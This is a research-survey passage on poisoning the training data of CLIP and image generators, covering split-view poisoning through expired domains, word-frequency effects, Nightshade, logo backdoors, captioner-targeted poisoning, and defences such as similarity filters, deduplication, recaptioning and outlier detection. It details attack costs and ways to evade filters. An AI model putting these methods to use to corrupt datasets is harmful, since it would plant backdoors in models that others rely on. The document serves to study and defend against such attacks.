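LAION describes the hashes as MD5 and SHA-1, whereas Carlini and colleagues list SHA-256 for these datasets. Cryptographers no longer recommend MD5 or SHA-1 because people have found ways to make two files with the same hash. For split-view poisoning, though, an attacker would have to match the hash of an existing picture, which is much harder.

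People still use these lists. In March 2026, the download counter for LAION's cleaned version of LAION-400M showed 2,577 downloads over the previous month, and in May the counter for the English part of LAION's Re-LAION-5B showed 1,781. These are downloads of list files, and many of the people who downloaded them may not have gone on to download the images. The documentation for img2dataset still has examples for COYO-700M, CommonPool and DataComp-1B, which consists of 1.4 billion pairs selected from CommonPool.

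Nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 measurement of how many images an attacker could buy. CommonPool would be an obvious dataset to measure, because everyone who wants its images has to collect them from the web, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out. Many of its links no longer work. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) used smaller selections from CommonPool and could download less than 90% of the images.

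The closest thing to a newer measurement comes from Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*. They were collecting images to recaption, and by 3 April 2026 they had tried 371.8 million DataComp addresses and downloaded 76.1% of the images. The domain name could not be found for 10.9 million of the addresses (2.9%).

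That is about four times the share of LAION-400M that was on expired domains in 2022, but the two figures measure different things. Carlini and colleagues required four failed lookups over three months, while a download program may record an error after a temporary fault. Oh and colleagues also had no reason to check whether the missing domains were for sale. Their figure suggests that expired domains are still common in these lists, but it does not show what an attack would cost now.

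Some newer datasets avoid the problem by storing the images. The maintainers of *Public Domain 12M* (2024), a collection of about 12 million images, keep their own copies, partly because other people can change what a web link returns. They can do this because the images are in the public domain. A public copy of LAION-5B's images would take up hundreds of terabytes and raise copyright and privacy problems.

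On 22 May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) released *AI Data Security*, guidance written with two other US agencies and with cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies describe split-view poisoning by name, call it "a viable threat from low-resource threat actors" (NSA, 2025), and give LAION-2B and COYO-700M as examples of vulnerable datasets. The costs they quote, $60 and $1,000, come from Carlini and colleagues' study rather than from a new measurement.

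The agencies advise maintainers to publish a hash for every image, download the data again periodically, and remove or flag anything that has changed. They advise users to discard any image that fails the hash check. This is sound advice for security, but the agencies don't discuss how much data it would affect. If other datasets change as quickly as CC3M did, a maintainer who followed it would have to remove or review more than half of the surviving images within five years.

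### Posting new pairs instead

An attacker can also put a new picture on the web with a new caption and hope that it ends up in a future dataset. The attacker then has full control of the caption, so they can use templates or carefully chosen sentences, and can target words that are rare on expired domains. This method can also reach private datasets, because it doesn't require a published list. Hashes don't protect against it, because the maintainers compute them from the false picture.

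The disadvantage is that the attacker can't be sure any of the pairs will get into a dataset. A crawler has to find the page, somebody has to build a dataset from that crawl, and the mismatched pair has to pass the similarity filter, which removes most pairs even without an attack. In split-view poisoning, the attacker knows that the address and caption are already in the dataset, and only has to wait for somebody to download the image.

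The evidence on how easily strangers can get material into a crawl is mostly about text for language models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) sampled 181,857 pages from a December 2025 release of Common Crawl and detected comment sections, where people who don't own the website can often add text, on 3.4% of them. But comment sections usually don't let visitors post an image with alt text, so this figure is weak evidence of how easily an attacker could plant image-caption pairs. The attacker would probably need their own website or one that accepts uploaded pictures with descriptions.

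Carlini and colleagues found a way to reduce the uncertainty for Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule. An attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied, so that the copy includes the false text before another editor removes it. They estimated that this would work for 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, ignoring limits on how quickly one person can edit. This attack also targets text, and nobody seems to have measured how many false image-caption pairs it would get into a dataset.

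For data straight from a web crawl, the 2025 agency guidance suggests trusting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would have to post the same false pair on many sites. But ordinary photos rarely appear with the same caption on many sites, so this rule would probably remove even more good data than checking hashes does.

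## Are frequent words easier to use?

"Dog" appears in many more captions than "alien", so an attacker might expect less trouble with it. Nobody seems to have tested this for targeted poisoning of CLIP, and the case for it rests on an argument:

1. The attacker has to use captions that already exist.
2. The more often a word appears in a corpus, the more usable captions the attacker can get.
3. The attack needs some minimum number of captions.
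4. So the attack fails for words that are too rare to supply that number.

The argument fits split-view poisoning best, because the captions there are fixed. Even then, it shows only that a word must reach a minimum frequency. Above that minimum, a more common word helps the attacker only by offering more captions to choose from.

### How many captions a word would supply

When Carlini and colleagues counted the images in LAION-400M, there were 408 million, of which about 2.9 million (0.71%) were on expired domains. Suppose an attacker could control all 2.9 million, and every word were as common in their captions as in the rest of the dataset. To get 1,000 captions containing a chosen word, the number in Carlini and colleagues' "apple" experiment, the attacker would need a word that appears in at least about 0.035% of captions (1,000 / 2,900,000).

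*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) measured word frequencies in LAION-Aesthetic, a 600-million-pair subset of LAION-5B that developers often use to train image generators. The table applies some of these frequencies to LAION-400M. The last column assumes a $1,000 budget, which would buy control of about 204,000 images.

| Word | Frequency | Captions on all expired domains | Captions for $1,000 |
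|---|---|---|---|
| night | 0.22% | 6,400 | 450 |
| portrait | 0.17% | 4,900 | 350 |
| dog | 0.1% | 2,900 | 200 |
| dragon | 0.049% | 1,400 | 100 |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 1,160 | 80 |
| anime | 0.027% | 780 | 55 |
| alien | 0.0087% | 250 | 18 |

If the attacker controlled every expired domain, "fantasy" would just qualify, but "alien" would fall well short. Most nouns would also fall short, since over 92% of those Shan and colleagues counted have a frequency below 0.04%.

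These figures are rough. LAION-Aesthetic favours attractive pictures, so words like "portrait" and "fantasy" are probably more common there than in LAION-400M. Some expired domains are not for sale, and buying all the others would cost far more than $1,000.

The assumption that words are evenly spread is probably the least realistic, and it makes the attack look harder than it is. Carlini and colleagues found 1,000 captions for each of ten labels, on domains that cost at most $1,000 in total. If words were evenly spread, no word in the table would supply 1,000 captions for $1,000, and each of the ten labels would have needed a frequency of about 0.49%, more than twice that of "night". Some of the labels may have been very common, but it is more likely that captions about one subject cluster on the same sites. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose domains by their captions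 as well as by price per image.

*ToxicTextCLIP* found that more than half of the ImageNet classes had fewer than 30 captions each in a corpus of about a million image-caption pairs. This shortage is mostly due to the corpus's small size. The same frequency, 30 in a million or 0.003%, would give about 12,000 captions in LAION-400M, about 87 of them on expired domains. The shortage could stop an attacker who depends on expired domains, but not one who can copy captions from anywhere.

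### Where the argument is weak

A word's frequency doesn't limit how many captions containing it are available to an attacker who posts new image-caption pairs and writes or generates the captions. The argument that frequent words are easier to use because more captions contain them therefore applies only to lists with fixed captions.

Even with such a list, the attacker can instead use captions that contain a related word. Shan and colleagues measured this wider supply as semantic frequency, the share of pairs linked to a word or to any other word with a similar CLIP text embedding. By this measure, "neon" rises from 0.024% to 0.93%, which would raise the supply on expired domains from about 700 captions to 27,000. "Alien" rises only from 0.0087% to 0.012%. The researchers based their similarity cutoff on typical distances between synonyms, but the nearly fortyfold increase for "neon" suggests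 that the measure also counts many captions that have little to do with neon. The number of usable captions for "neon" is probably somewhere between 700 and 27,000.

Not all matching captions are usable, and the usable share may fall as words get more common. In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) searched 1.6 billion captions for about 500,000 words and phrases. The most common matches were "of", "in" and "and", which describe nothing visible. "Photo" had 54 million matches, including captions such as "untitled photo". An attacker would normally choose the name of an object, but common object names such as "apple" can have the same problem to a lesser degree. The usable share should matter most when matching captions are scarce, but nobody seems to have measured how it changes with word frequency.

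The minimum number of captions is the least certain part of the argument. Carlini and colleagues tested only 1,000 captions per label, so we don't know from their work whether fewer would be enough. If 250 were enough, a word would need a frequency of only 0.0086%, and even "alien" would be just frequent enough. If 35 were enough, the required frequency would fall to 0.0012%. *ToxicTextCLIP* found no further improvement with more than 35 captions per image, but its models were trained on only a million pairs, and an attack on LAION-400M probably needs more captions.

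That experiment cannot show whether common words work better, because all ten labels had enough captions. Four of the attacks failed anyway, so having enough captions does not guarantee success.

### Corpora that limit the pairs per word

OpenAI collected at most 20,000 image-caption pairs per query for CLIP's training data, which limited how much each word could contribute. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the queries were all words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, pairs of words that often occur together, the titles of popular Wikipedia articles, and entries from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings.

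Xu and colleagues reconstructed this procedure under the name MetaCLIP and published the code. Their 1.6 billion captions had 5.6 billion matches with the entries on their list, an average of 3.5 per caption. About 114,000 entries had no matches, while the 16,000 entries with more than 20,000 matches each accounted for about 95% of the total.

MetaCLIP applies the cap by random selection. If an entry has $n$ matches and the cap is $t$, the entry selects each of its pairs with probability $\min(1, t/n)$. The pair stays in the dataset if at least one of the entries in its caption selects it:

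$$P(\text{keep}) = 1 - \prod_{e}\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{t}{n_e}\right)\right)$$

The product runs over all entries $e$ that the caption matches. If "dog" appeared in 0.1% of captions, it would have 408,000 matches in a pool of 408 million pairs. With a cap of 20,000, a caption that matches only "dog" has a 4.9% chance of staying. If it also matches an entry with 60,000 matches, the chance rises to 37%. A caption always stays if it matches at least one entry with 20,000 or fewer matches.

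The cap is therefore less strict than it seems. Xu and colleagues write that it leaves only 20,000 of the 54 million captions with "photo", but that figure counts only the captions selected by the entry "photo". Other entries select many more captions that contain the word. MetaCLIP keeps a quarter of all pairs, 400 million out of 1.6 billion. If captions with "photo" were kept at that rate, more than 13 million of them would remain.

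The cap's effect on an attack depends on when the false pairs enter the data. If the attacker posts them on the web before the selection, the cap applies to them as it does to clean pairs. Of 1,000 planted captions that match only "dog", about 49 would remain, while all 1,000 would remain if they matched only an entry with 10,000 other captions. Rare words are easier for this attacker to use, because a very common word requires many more planted pairs for the same result.

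In split-view poisoning, the attacker replaces the pictures after the pairs are selected, so the selection removes no poisoned pairs, but it leaves fewer captions for the attacker to use. If it kept exactly 20,000 pairs for a word and 0.71% of them were on expired domains, the attacker would have about 140, however common the word was on the web. The true number would be higher, since the selection also keeps captions that contain the word when they match other entries.

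Most open versions of CLIP do not use such a cap. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, they mostly train on LAION's datasets, which LAION selected by similarity score, not word counts. But caps can also improve accuracy, which gives developers a reason to adopt them apart from security. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on 400 million matched pairs without the cap classified 60.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 65.5% for one trained on capped data.

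Xu and colleagues raised the cap to 170,000 for a dataset of 2.5 billion pairs. In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the method to more than 300 languages and found that a cap chosen for English was too high for smaller languages. They set a separate cap for each language so that entries below it always account for 6% of the matches. The same number of captions for "dog" could therefore be over the cap in one language and under it in another.

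*MicroCLIP* (2026) applies the same formula to microscope images, with a cap of 5,000 for each combination of cell structure and cell line. *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Pre-training with Image-text Pair Pruning Based on Word Frequency* (2024) uses another method, which removes pairs according to how common the words in their captions are. Models trained on half of CC3M reached 13.4% accuracy on ImageNet with this method, 12.9% with MetaCLIP's and 11.5% with a baseline selection. Training on all of CC3M gave 17.4%, so the selection recovered only part of the accuracy lost by using less data.

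### Rarer words are easier to corrupt in image generators

Rare words were easier to attack in the only direct test of word frequency, which was on image generators. Nightshade targets text-to-image diffusion models, which learn from image-caption pairs to make pictures from written prompts. The attacker chooses a word such as "dog" and tries to make the model draw something else, such as a cat.

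Such an attack can work on a huge dataset because only a small share of the pairs in any dataset are about any one thing, which Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity. To change what a model generates for "dog", an attacker has to outweigh the clean pairs about dogs and similar animals, but not the hundreds of millions of other pairs.

Shan and colleagues began with simple mislabelling, pairing captions about dogs with pictures of cats. They attacked 121 concepts, 91 of them kinds of object and 30 of them art styles. They counted an attack as successful if the generated picture no longer showed the concept in the prompt, whether or not it showed the attacker's replacement. A CLIP classifier and human volunteers judged the pictures separately.

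| Model | Clean pairs related to an average concept | Mislabelled pairs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained from scratch on 1 million pairs from CC3M | 2,260 | 500 | 77% (CLIP), 82% (people) |
| same | 2,260 | 1,000 | 92% (CLIP), 98% (people) |
| three pretrained models, updated on 100,000 pairs from LAION | 986,000 | 750 | 85% |
| same | 986,000 | 1,000 | over 90% |

For the pretrained models, the 750 false pairs greatly outnumbered the clean pairs about the same concept that the model was learning from during the attack. The models had already learned from most of the nearly one million clean pairs before then. If 986,000 of about 600 million earlier pairs were about a given concept, an update of 100,000 pairs would contain only about 160 more. (The paper's appendix gives the size of the update as 50,000, which would make it about 80.)

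The researchers compared 15 kinds of object in the model trained from scratch, and the attack worked better on the rarer ones. Success was only weakly correlated with word frequency but strongly correlated with semantic frequency. The researchers show this in plots without giving correlation coefficients, and 15 is a small sample.

The two measures can rank words differently. "Neon" is about half as common as "dragon" if you count only the word itself, but nine times as common if you include related words (0.93% against 0.104%). Based on Shan and colleagues' evidence, "dragon" should be easier to corrupt.

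Related words probably matter because a model does not learn each word separately. After the researchers poisoned one concept in the image generator SDXL with 100 of their improved samples, the attack succeeded on 85% of pictures for that concept and 76% for the concepts closest to it, but only 5% for distant ones. If false pairs about dogs also change "puppy", clean pairs about puppies presumably help protect "dog".

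Nightshade's improved samples use captions that focus on the chosen word and pictures that all push the model in the same direction, so about 100 samples can be enough. When the researchers added clean pairs related to a concept, the number of these poisoned pairs needed for 90% success rose in proportion, averaging 2% of the clean pairs. That would be about 45 for the average concept, which has 2,260 clean pairs. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of 15 objects, because words differ in many ways besides frequency. For example, art styles were easier to corrupt than objects, perhaps because a style affects the whole picture.

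Common words make the poison harder to find by counting captions. A thousand extra captions raise the count of a word with 408,000 captions by only 0.25%, but they more than triple the count of a word with 400. Still, such a check would give a developer many false alarms. When Shan and colleagues repeatedly drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B, on average more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30%. The check would also miss split-view poisoning, which leaves the captions unchanged.

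### Rare in training, common in use

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Silent Branding Attack* about how often people use a word after training. They put a logo into training pictures so that an image generator would add it to new ones. The basic version of the attack uses no trigger phrase and needs a lot of poisoned data. When a quarter of the training pictures contained the logo, it appeared in 10.5% of generated pictures.

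The attack became much more efficient when the researchers tied the logo to particular words. In one version they added "4K, high quality" only to the captions of pictures with the logo, and in another they put the logo only into pictures of backpacks:

| Share of training pictures with the logo | No trigger | "4K, high quality" | "backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | not reported | 45.5% | 48.5% |
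| 10% | not reported | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |

The last three columns show the percentage of generated pictures that contained the logo. Jang and colleagues explain that the attack is most efficient when a phrase is rare in the training data but common in people's prompts. Few clean pictures then interfere with the phrase's association with the logo, and many users still trigger it. They did not vary how rare the phrase was, so this is an interpretation, not a measured effect. They also fine-tuned a pretrained model on a few thousand pictures, among which "4K, high quality" was rare, though the phrase is common on the web.

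Whether people use a word also matters for an attack on CLIP. Attaching a photo to a word would achieve little if no user includes that word in a classifier's list of labels, so an attacker has a reason to prefer a common word even if a rare one is easier to attach.

### Why the two kinds of attack could differ

Nightshade's results may not carry over to a photo that the attacker wants CLIP to mislabel. In a word-side attack, clean pairs about dogs hinder the attacker because they keep teaching the model that "dog" means a dog. In an image-side attack, the attacker wants CLIP to place a bicycle photo near texts about apples. Clean pairs about apples help keep those texts in place, so they could make the attack easier. This is an inference from the geometry, and none of these papers tests it.

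The spring model can give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Until now, all its springs were equally strong. Let $k$ instead be the strength of the springs between the captions and their own apple photos, relative to the others, with larger values for words that have more clean pairs. With $n$ different captions, the bicycle photo then stops at an angle of

$$\theta = \frac{90nk}{nk + k + 1}$$

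degrees, where 0° is the position of the bicycle texts and 90° that of the apple texts. A classifier returns "apple" if the angle is over 45°.

| Strength of the clean springs, $k$ | 4 captions | 35 captions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24° | 68° |
| 0.25 | 40° | 79° |
| 1 | 60° | 85° |
| 4 | 69° | 87° |

With four captions, the attack succeeds except for words with weak clean springs. With 35, it succeeds for every word. If the model is roughly right, a common target word helps in a very small attack but makes little difference in a larger one. However, the relationship between $k$ and word frequency is a guess.

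In the model, the classifier's own texts about apples also stay at 90°, but this might not hold for a very rare word. If the training data contained almost no clean pairs with the word, the classifier's text could move toward the photo along with the poisoned captions. The photo might then get the false label without moving much itself, and a linear probe would probably still label it correctly.

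Only clean pairs with pictures similar to the target photo counteract an image-side attack, so Nightshade's rule might apply to the photo's real subject rather than the target word. If so, a photo of a common object such as a bicycle would be harder to relabel than a photo of something rare, whichever false label the attacker chose.

### An experiment that would settle it

Changing the frequency of the same words would be a better test than comparing common words with rare ones, which also differ in meaning, number of senses and caption quality. Researchers could take several dozen object names that are common in CC3M, write the same number of captions for each, and pair the captions with randomly chosen photos. They would then train models with all, a tenth or a hundredth of each word's clean pairs, replacing the removed pairs with unrelated ones to keep the dataset the same size.

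They would need to repeat this with different numbers of captions, perhaps 3, 10 and 35, since the effect may disappear in larger attacks. Each model's training data could include attacks on many words at once, as in Carlini and Terzis's experiments. Their models took about 100 GPU-hours each on CC3M, so ten models for each combination would take about 9,000 GPU-hours.

For each photo, the researchers would record the zero-shot label, the label from a linear probe, and the photo's rank in a search for the target word. They could also train a second set of models, varying the clean pairs about the photo's real subject in the same way.

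If clean pairs do stabilize the target word, removing them should make the linear probe harder to fool, at least in the smallest attacks, and the photo should rank higher in searches for that word. If the probe became easier to fool instead, Nightshade's rule would hold for both kinds of attack, and any attacker who can write the captions would find rare words easier to use.

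## What filtering and recaptioning do to poisoned pairs

After a crawler collects a poisoned pair, developers usually clean the data before training. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, this cleaning usually includes basic checks on caption length, image size and language. A bicycle photo of normal size with the caption "ripe apples in a bowl" passes all of these. Filters that compare images with captions, searches for duplicate images, and software that writes new captions are more likely to remove the pair or replace its caption.

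### Image-text similarity filters

A similarity filter runs the picture and the caption through a pretrained CLIP model and drops the pair if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is too low. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues chose a minimum of 0.3 for LAION-400M by looking at examples. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) lowered it to 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for all others, which they scored with a multilingual model. *Who's in and who's out?* describes the same kind of filter in DataComp.

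A mismatched pair should score low because the filter's model has not trained on it and still places the bicycle photo near texts about bicycles. Yang, He and colleagues measured similarities of around 0.25 for clean pairs and around 0.15 for poisoned pairs in the data for one of their attacks on image search. (They report cosine distances of 0.75 and 0.85, which are one minus the similarity.) They suggest that developers label a random sample by hand and use it to choose a threshold. Their own threshold was equivalent to a similarity of 0.20.

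LAION's thresholds are much stricter, if the scores are comparable. Even the typical clean pair in that experiment would have failed at 0.28, so most false pairs that an attacker simply posts on the web would probably not get into a LAION dataset. The exceptions would be false labels that nearly fit, such as "apple" for a photo of a pear. The filter discards a great deal of data, but developers already accept that loss to improve quality, so they give up nothing extra for this protection.

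Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman object that such a filter needs a CLIP model trained on clean data, and report that it does not work as a defence when a model is trained from scratch. Public CLIP models weaken the first objection but don't remove it. LAION filtered with OpenAI's model, whose training data OpenAI never released. If that data had contained the same bicycle photo with apple captions, the filter would probably have given the false pairs high scores. But the attacker would have had to poison both datasets with the same photo and word.

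Split-view poisoning avoids the filter because the attacker replaces the picture after the filter has run. LAION's lists make this easy to overlook. They include each pair's similarity score, so a user can raise the threshold without running CLIP again, but that score was computed from the original picture. To check the new picture, a user has to download it and compute the score again.

Recomputing the similarity scores could be a useful compromise for people who find that integrity hashes reject too many usable images. A resized photo of an apple fails a hash check but still fits its caption, so a similarity filter should keep it and drop the bicycle photo. This would not stop an attacker who alters the bicycle photo to score well.

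### Duplicate removal

Targeted poisoning puts one picture into the dataset many times, which ought to be conspicuous. Whether it is depends on how the developer looks for duplicates:

- Exact matching compares cryptographic hashes and finds only identical files.
- Perceptual matching compares perceptual hashes, which tolerate resizing and recompression.
- Embedding-based matching runs the pictures through an encoder and treats two as duplicates if their embeddings are nearly the same.

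Carlini and colleagues used several of these methods to look for swapped pictures. In CC3M, exact matching flagged two more suspicious domains than perceptual similarity did. Both were false alarms, because the domains had kept their owners and the pictures had only been re-encoded. In LAION-400M, they counted a picture as changed if its CLIP embedding had a similarity below 0.99 to the original's. By this measure, 183 million pictures, about 45% of the dataset, had changed after nine months. They had already counted 175 million after five months, so many of these differences may have come from how the pictures were processed and not from changes on the websites. A developer who used such a strict threshold to find duplicates would instead miss many altered copies.

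If a developer found every copy of the bicycle photo and kept only one, the attacker would be left with a single caption, which is too little to change the label in the spring model. Removing duplicate pictures could therefore reduce an attack with 1,000 pairs to almost nothing. LAION's method doesn't do this, because it matches web addresses and captions. To defend against split-view poisoning, the developer would also have to look for duplicates after downloading the images.

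Keeping only one caption per picture also discards correct captions, since shops and newspapers often reuse a picture with different ones. A developer could keep a few captions per picture instead, but even three poisoned pairs can be enough for the attack to work.

Carlini and Terzis don't expect duplicate removal to stop their attack, because developers use it to remove obvious noise, not for security. Small changes to the images or captions defeat exact matching, and the researchers report that these changes don't weaken the attack. They also argue that an attacker will always be able to evade more sophisticated detectors, because these use neural networks, which small changes to an image can fool.

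That is convincing for exact matching. How easily the attacker would succeed against embedding-based matching is less clear, because the copies would have to register as different in the detector but similar in the model under attack, which Carlini and Terzis do not test.

### Recaptioning

Many developers now replace web captions with ones a vision-language model writes from the image, because alt text is often poor and better captions make better models. This recaptioning is a serious obstacle to targeted attacks. The captioning model describes a photo of a bicycle as a bicycle, whatever the attacker wrote, so the poisoned pair becomes a correct training example.

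The best evidence on how common recaptioning is comes from image generators. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked up how the developers of 13 generators had captioned their training images, and found no information for three. Of the other ten, all eight from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 (2023) onwards used captions written by a vision-language model. The two older ones were versions of Stable Diffusion.

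The newest model in that survey is from October 2024, and there seems to be no similar count for 2025 or 2026, or for CLIP-style encoders. Recaptioning is not limited to generators. In 2026, Oh and colleagues were collecting hundreds of millions of DataComp images to recaption. But many CLIP models still train on web text, and a developer who mixes old and new captions keeps some of the poisoned captions.

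Recaptioning also has to happen after the download to stop split-view poisoning. If somebody publishes a list of web addresses with improved captions, an attacker who controls the addresses can still replace the pictures, and the captions will stay the same. The new captions might even suit the attacker better, since they describe the original pictures and contain less advertising.

### Poisoning through the captioning model

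Wu and colleagues asked whether an attacker could make the captioning model write the false caption. The attacker slightly alters a picture, say of a statue, so that people still see a statue but the model describes a cat. The developer then trains on the picture with the false caption that its own captioning model wrote.

The researchers tested the attack on three open captioning models, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, with pictures from two large datasets. An attempt counted as a success only if the caption mentioned the false subject, left out the real one, and fitted a picture of the false subject better. The attack succeeded for about 72% of pictures from LAION-Aesthetic and 91% from a collection of mostly detailed photographs. The researchers think plain backgrounds leave less room to hide the changes.

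They then trained image generators on the resulting pairs and checked how often a request for a cat, for example, no longer produced one:

| Model and training | Altered pictures per subject | Share of the training data | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned | 125 | 25% | 88% to 98% |
| SDXL, fine-tuned | 125 | 25% | 94% |
| FLUX, fine-tuned | 125 | 25% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, from scratch | 500 | about 2.5% | 97% |

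The share covers all 25 attacked subjects together. With 25 altered pictures per subject, the attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1 still succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 9% for a clean model. These poisoning rates are very high for this field. The researchers also used only pictures that the captioning model had already mislabelled, so a real attacker would have to plant more.

Commercial captioning services were harder to mislead, and the researchers had no access to the models behind them. Microsoft's service still mislabelled 42% of the altered pictures, and Google's mislabelled 45%. Generators fine-tuned on the mislabelled pictures failed on 82% and 73% of requests, respectively. Wu and colleagues told both companies about the work, and Microsoft replied that it had no security impact.

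These are word-side attacks on generators, and Wu and colleagues did not try to make CLIP mislabel one particular photo. That might be harder after recaptioning, because a captioning model would probably describe copies of the same altered photo in much the same words, so the attacker would lose the variety of captions that moves the photo's embedding.

### What the countermeasures cost

Wu and colleagues tested two kinds of defence on the four pairs of subjects that were easiest to attack. One was to process the pictures before captioning them. JPEG compression stopped the mislabelling completely, but the captioning model mislabelled 89% of the pictures when the attacker prepared for compression.

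The other defense was to filter the captioned pairs. The researchers set each filter so that it also removed 5% of the clean pairs. A filter for image quality caught 6% of the poisoned pairs, one for caption quality caught 1%, and one for high training loss caught 45%. A CLIP similarity filter caught all of them, but it caught only 6% when the attacker knew about it and prepared for it. It also caught only 13% of the pictures made for the commercial services, even though the researchers had not designed those to pass the filter.

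Poisoned pairs are so rare that nearly everything the filter removes is clean. Removing 5% of LAION-400M would discard about 20 million pairs. If 1,000 pairs were poisoned, a developer would lose about 20,000 clean pairs for each poisoned one, even if the filter caught every poisoned pair. Wu and colleagues add that a filter on training loss probably removes the unfamiliar examples a model would learn most from.

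A more thorough method, DiffPure, uses an image generator to remove the attacker's changes. It reduced mislabelling to 1.7%, even for pictures prepared to get past the other defences. But it damaged clean pictures, and the average similarity between the new captions and the original images fell from 0.31 to 0.24. More than a quarter of the dataset would then fail a common quality threshold of 0.2. Processing 50,000 images took one GPU over 26 days, so processing LAION-400M would take it almost 600 years.

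Developers can also use several captioning models. When Wu and colleagues chose at random among the captions from three models, the share of mislabelled pictures fell to 38%, but the attack on the generator still succeeded 60% of the time. When they chose the caption with the highest CLIP similarity instead, 99% of the pictures were mislabelled, because the attacker had prepared them to score well on that measure.

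### Searching a finished dataset for outliers

Huang and colleagues instead use the poisoned model to find the poisoned pairs. The developer first trains CLIP on the suspect data as usual. Fitting the false captions moves the target photo away from similar photos, so it should end up in a sparse part of the embedding space.

To measure this, the researchers compare each image $q$ with a random batch of 2,048 pairs. They find its $k$ nearest neighbours among the images and texts, with $k$ = 16, and calculate

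$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \text{NN}_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $\text{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of $q$'s $k$ nearest neighbours, and $d_k$ is the distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. SLOF stands for simplified local outlier factor. An ordinary image has a score around 1. If an image is 0.9 from its 16th nearest neighbour, and each of its neighbours is 0.6 from its own 16th nearest neighbour, the image has a score of 1.5, which makes it suspicious.

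Using a random batch saves time and also helps separate a poisoned photo from its copies. In the full dataset, the photo's nearest neighbours would be those copies, so it would appear to be in a crowded area. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 contains on average only 0.2 poisoned pairs, so two copies are rarely in the same batch. In a test with a patch backdoor at a rate of 10%, a batch contained about 200 poisoned pairs, and the method did badly until the researchers raised $k$ to 256.

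The table shows the results for the "banana" attack, which used about 230 poisoned pairs. AUC is the probability that a poisoned pair gets a higher score than a clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean pairs a developer would remove to catch 95% of the poisoned ones.

| Method | AUC, ResNet-50 | False positives, ResNet-50 | AUC, ViT-B/16 | False positives, ViT-B/16 |
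|---|---|---|---|---|
| distance to the 16th neighbour | 99.96% | 0.05% | 95.71% | 6.10% |
| SLOF | 99.96% | 0.06% | 98.51% | 5.72% |
| Cognitive Distillation | 99.99% | 0.01% | 54.63% | 72.59% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 55.37% | 89.25% | 58.79% | 86.63% |

The last two methods come from research on supervised classifiers. With ResNet-50, the simple distance measure would remove about 1,150 clean pairs to catch 95% of the poison, or around five clean pairs for each poisoned one. With ViT-B/16, SLOF would remove about 130,000 clean pairs. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 model and then training any encoder the developer wants.

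A developer does not know where to set the threshold, so the researchers also tried removing the 10% of pairs with the highest scores on DAO, a refined version of SLOF, and training a new ResNet-50 model on the rest. The model no longer labeled the photo "banana", and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 16.8% to 16.3%. Success rates fell below 1% for six of eight backdoors, but the other two still worked 9.6% and 15.0% of the time.

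The search took about 15 minutes on four GPUs, but training the first model took around 100 GPU-hours, and the developer has to train again afterwards. The main uncertainty is whether the method works for smaller attacks. The lowest poisoning rate Huang and colleagues tested was 0.01%, which is 40 times the rate for each target image in the LAION-400M experiment and 100 times the rate in the three-pair attack.

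Li and colleagues have a more general criticism. They argue that poisoned pairs do their damage together, while existing filters, including this one, judge each pair separately. A set of poisoned pairs could look clean on every measure and still change the model. Huang and colleagues' results for targeted poisoning don't support much pessimism, but a backdoor with true captions comes closer to what Li and colleagues describe. To catch 95% of those poisoned pairs with ViT-B/16, SLOF would have to remove 79% of the clean data. (That backdoor worked only 19% of the time, so there was less for the detector to find.)

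### Accidental cases in CC3M

Huang and colleagues also ranked the images in CC3M without adding any poison, and checked the most suspicious ones by hand. Many were placeholders that read "this image is no longer available", which websites return in place of missing pictures. The dataset still pairs them with the missing pictures' captions. As in targeted poisoning, one picture appears with many captions, but these captions have no subject in common, so they don't give the placeholder any particular label. The researchers think such junk explains why removing 10% of the data did so little harm.

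The ranking also turned up the 798 birthday cake pictures, which share the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The caption is true, so a similarity filter would be unlikely to remove these pairs, and recaptioning would probably give them similar descriptions again. The simplest remedy would be embedding-based duplicate removal. The developer would lose very little by keeping only one pair, since the pictures and captions are nearly the same.

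## Training and repair methods that weaken the link

Some researchers leave the false pairs in the data and change how CLIP trains, so the pairs do less harm. Others repair the model after training. Most of the training methods rely on the model needing time to fit a false pair. Early in training, a bicycle photo should still be closer to texts about bicycles than to texts about apples.

### Swapping captions during training

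In 2023, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman published RoCLIP, a training method that keeps a changing pool of captions, equal in number to about 2% of the dataset's image-caption pairs. In two of every three epochs, the model trains on each image with its own caption, and in the third, with the caption in the pool most similar to the image. A photo of an apple will usually be matched with another caption about apples. The bicycle photo should be matched with one about bicycles, or at worst an unrelated one. RoCLIP also alters the images and captions at random throughout training, for example by cropping a picture or replacing a word with a synonym.

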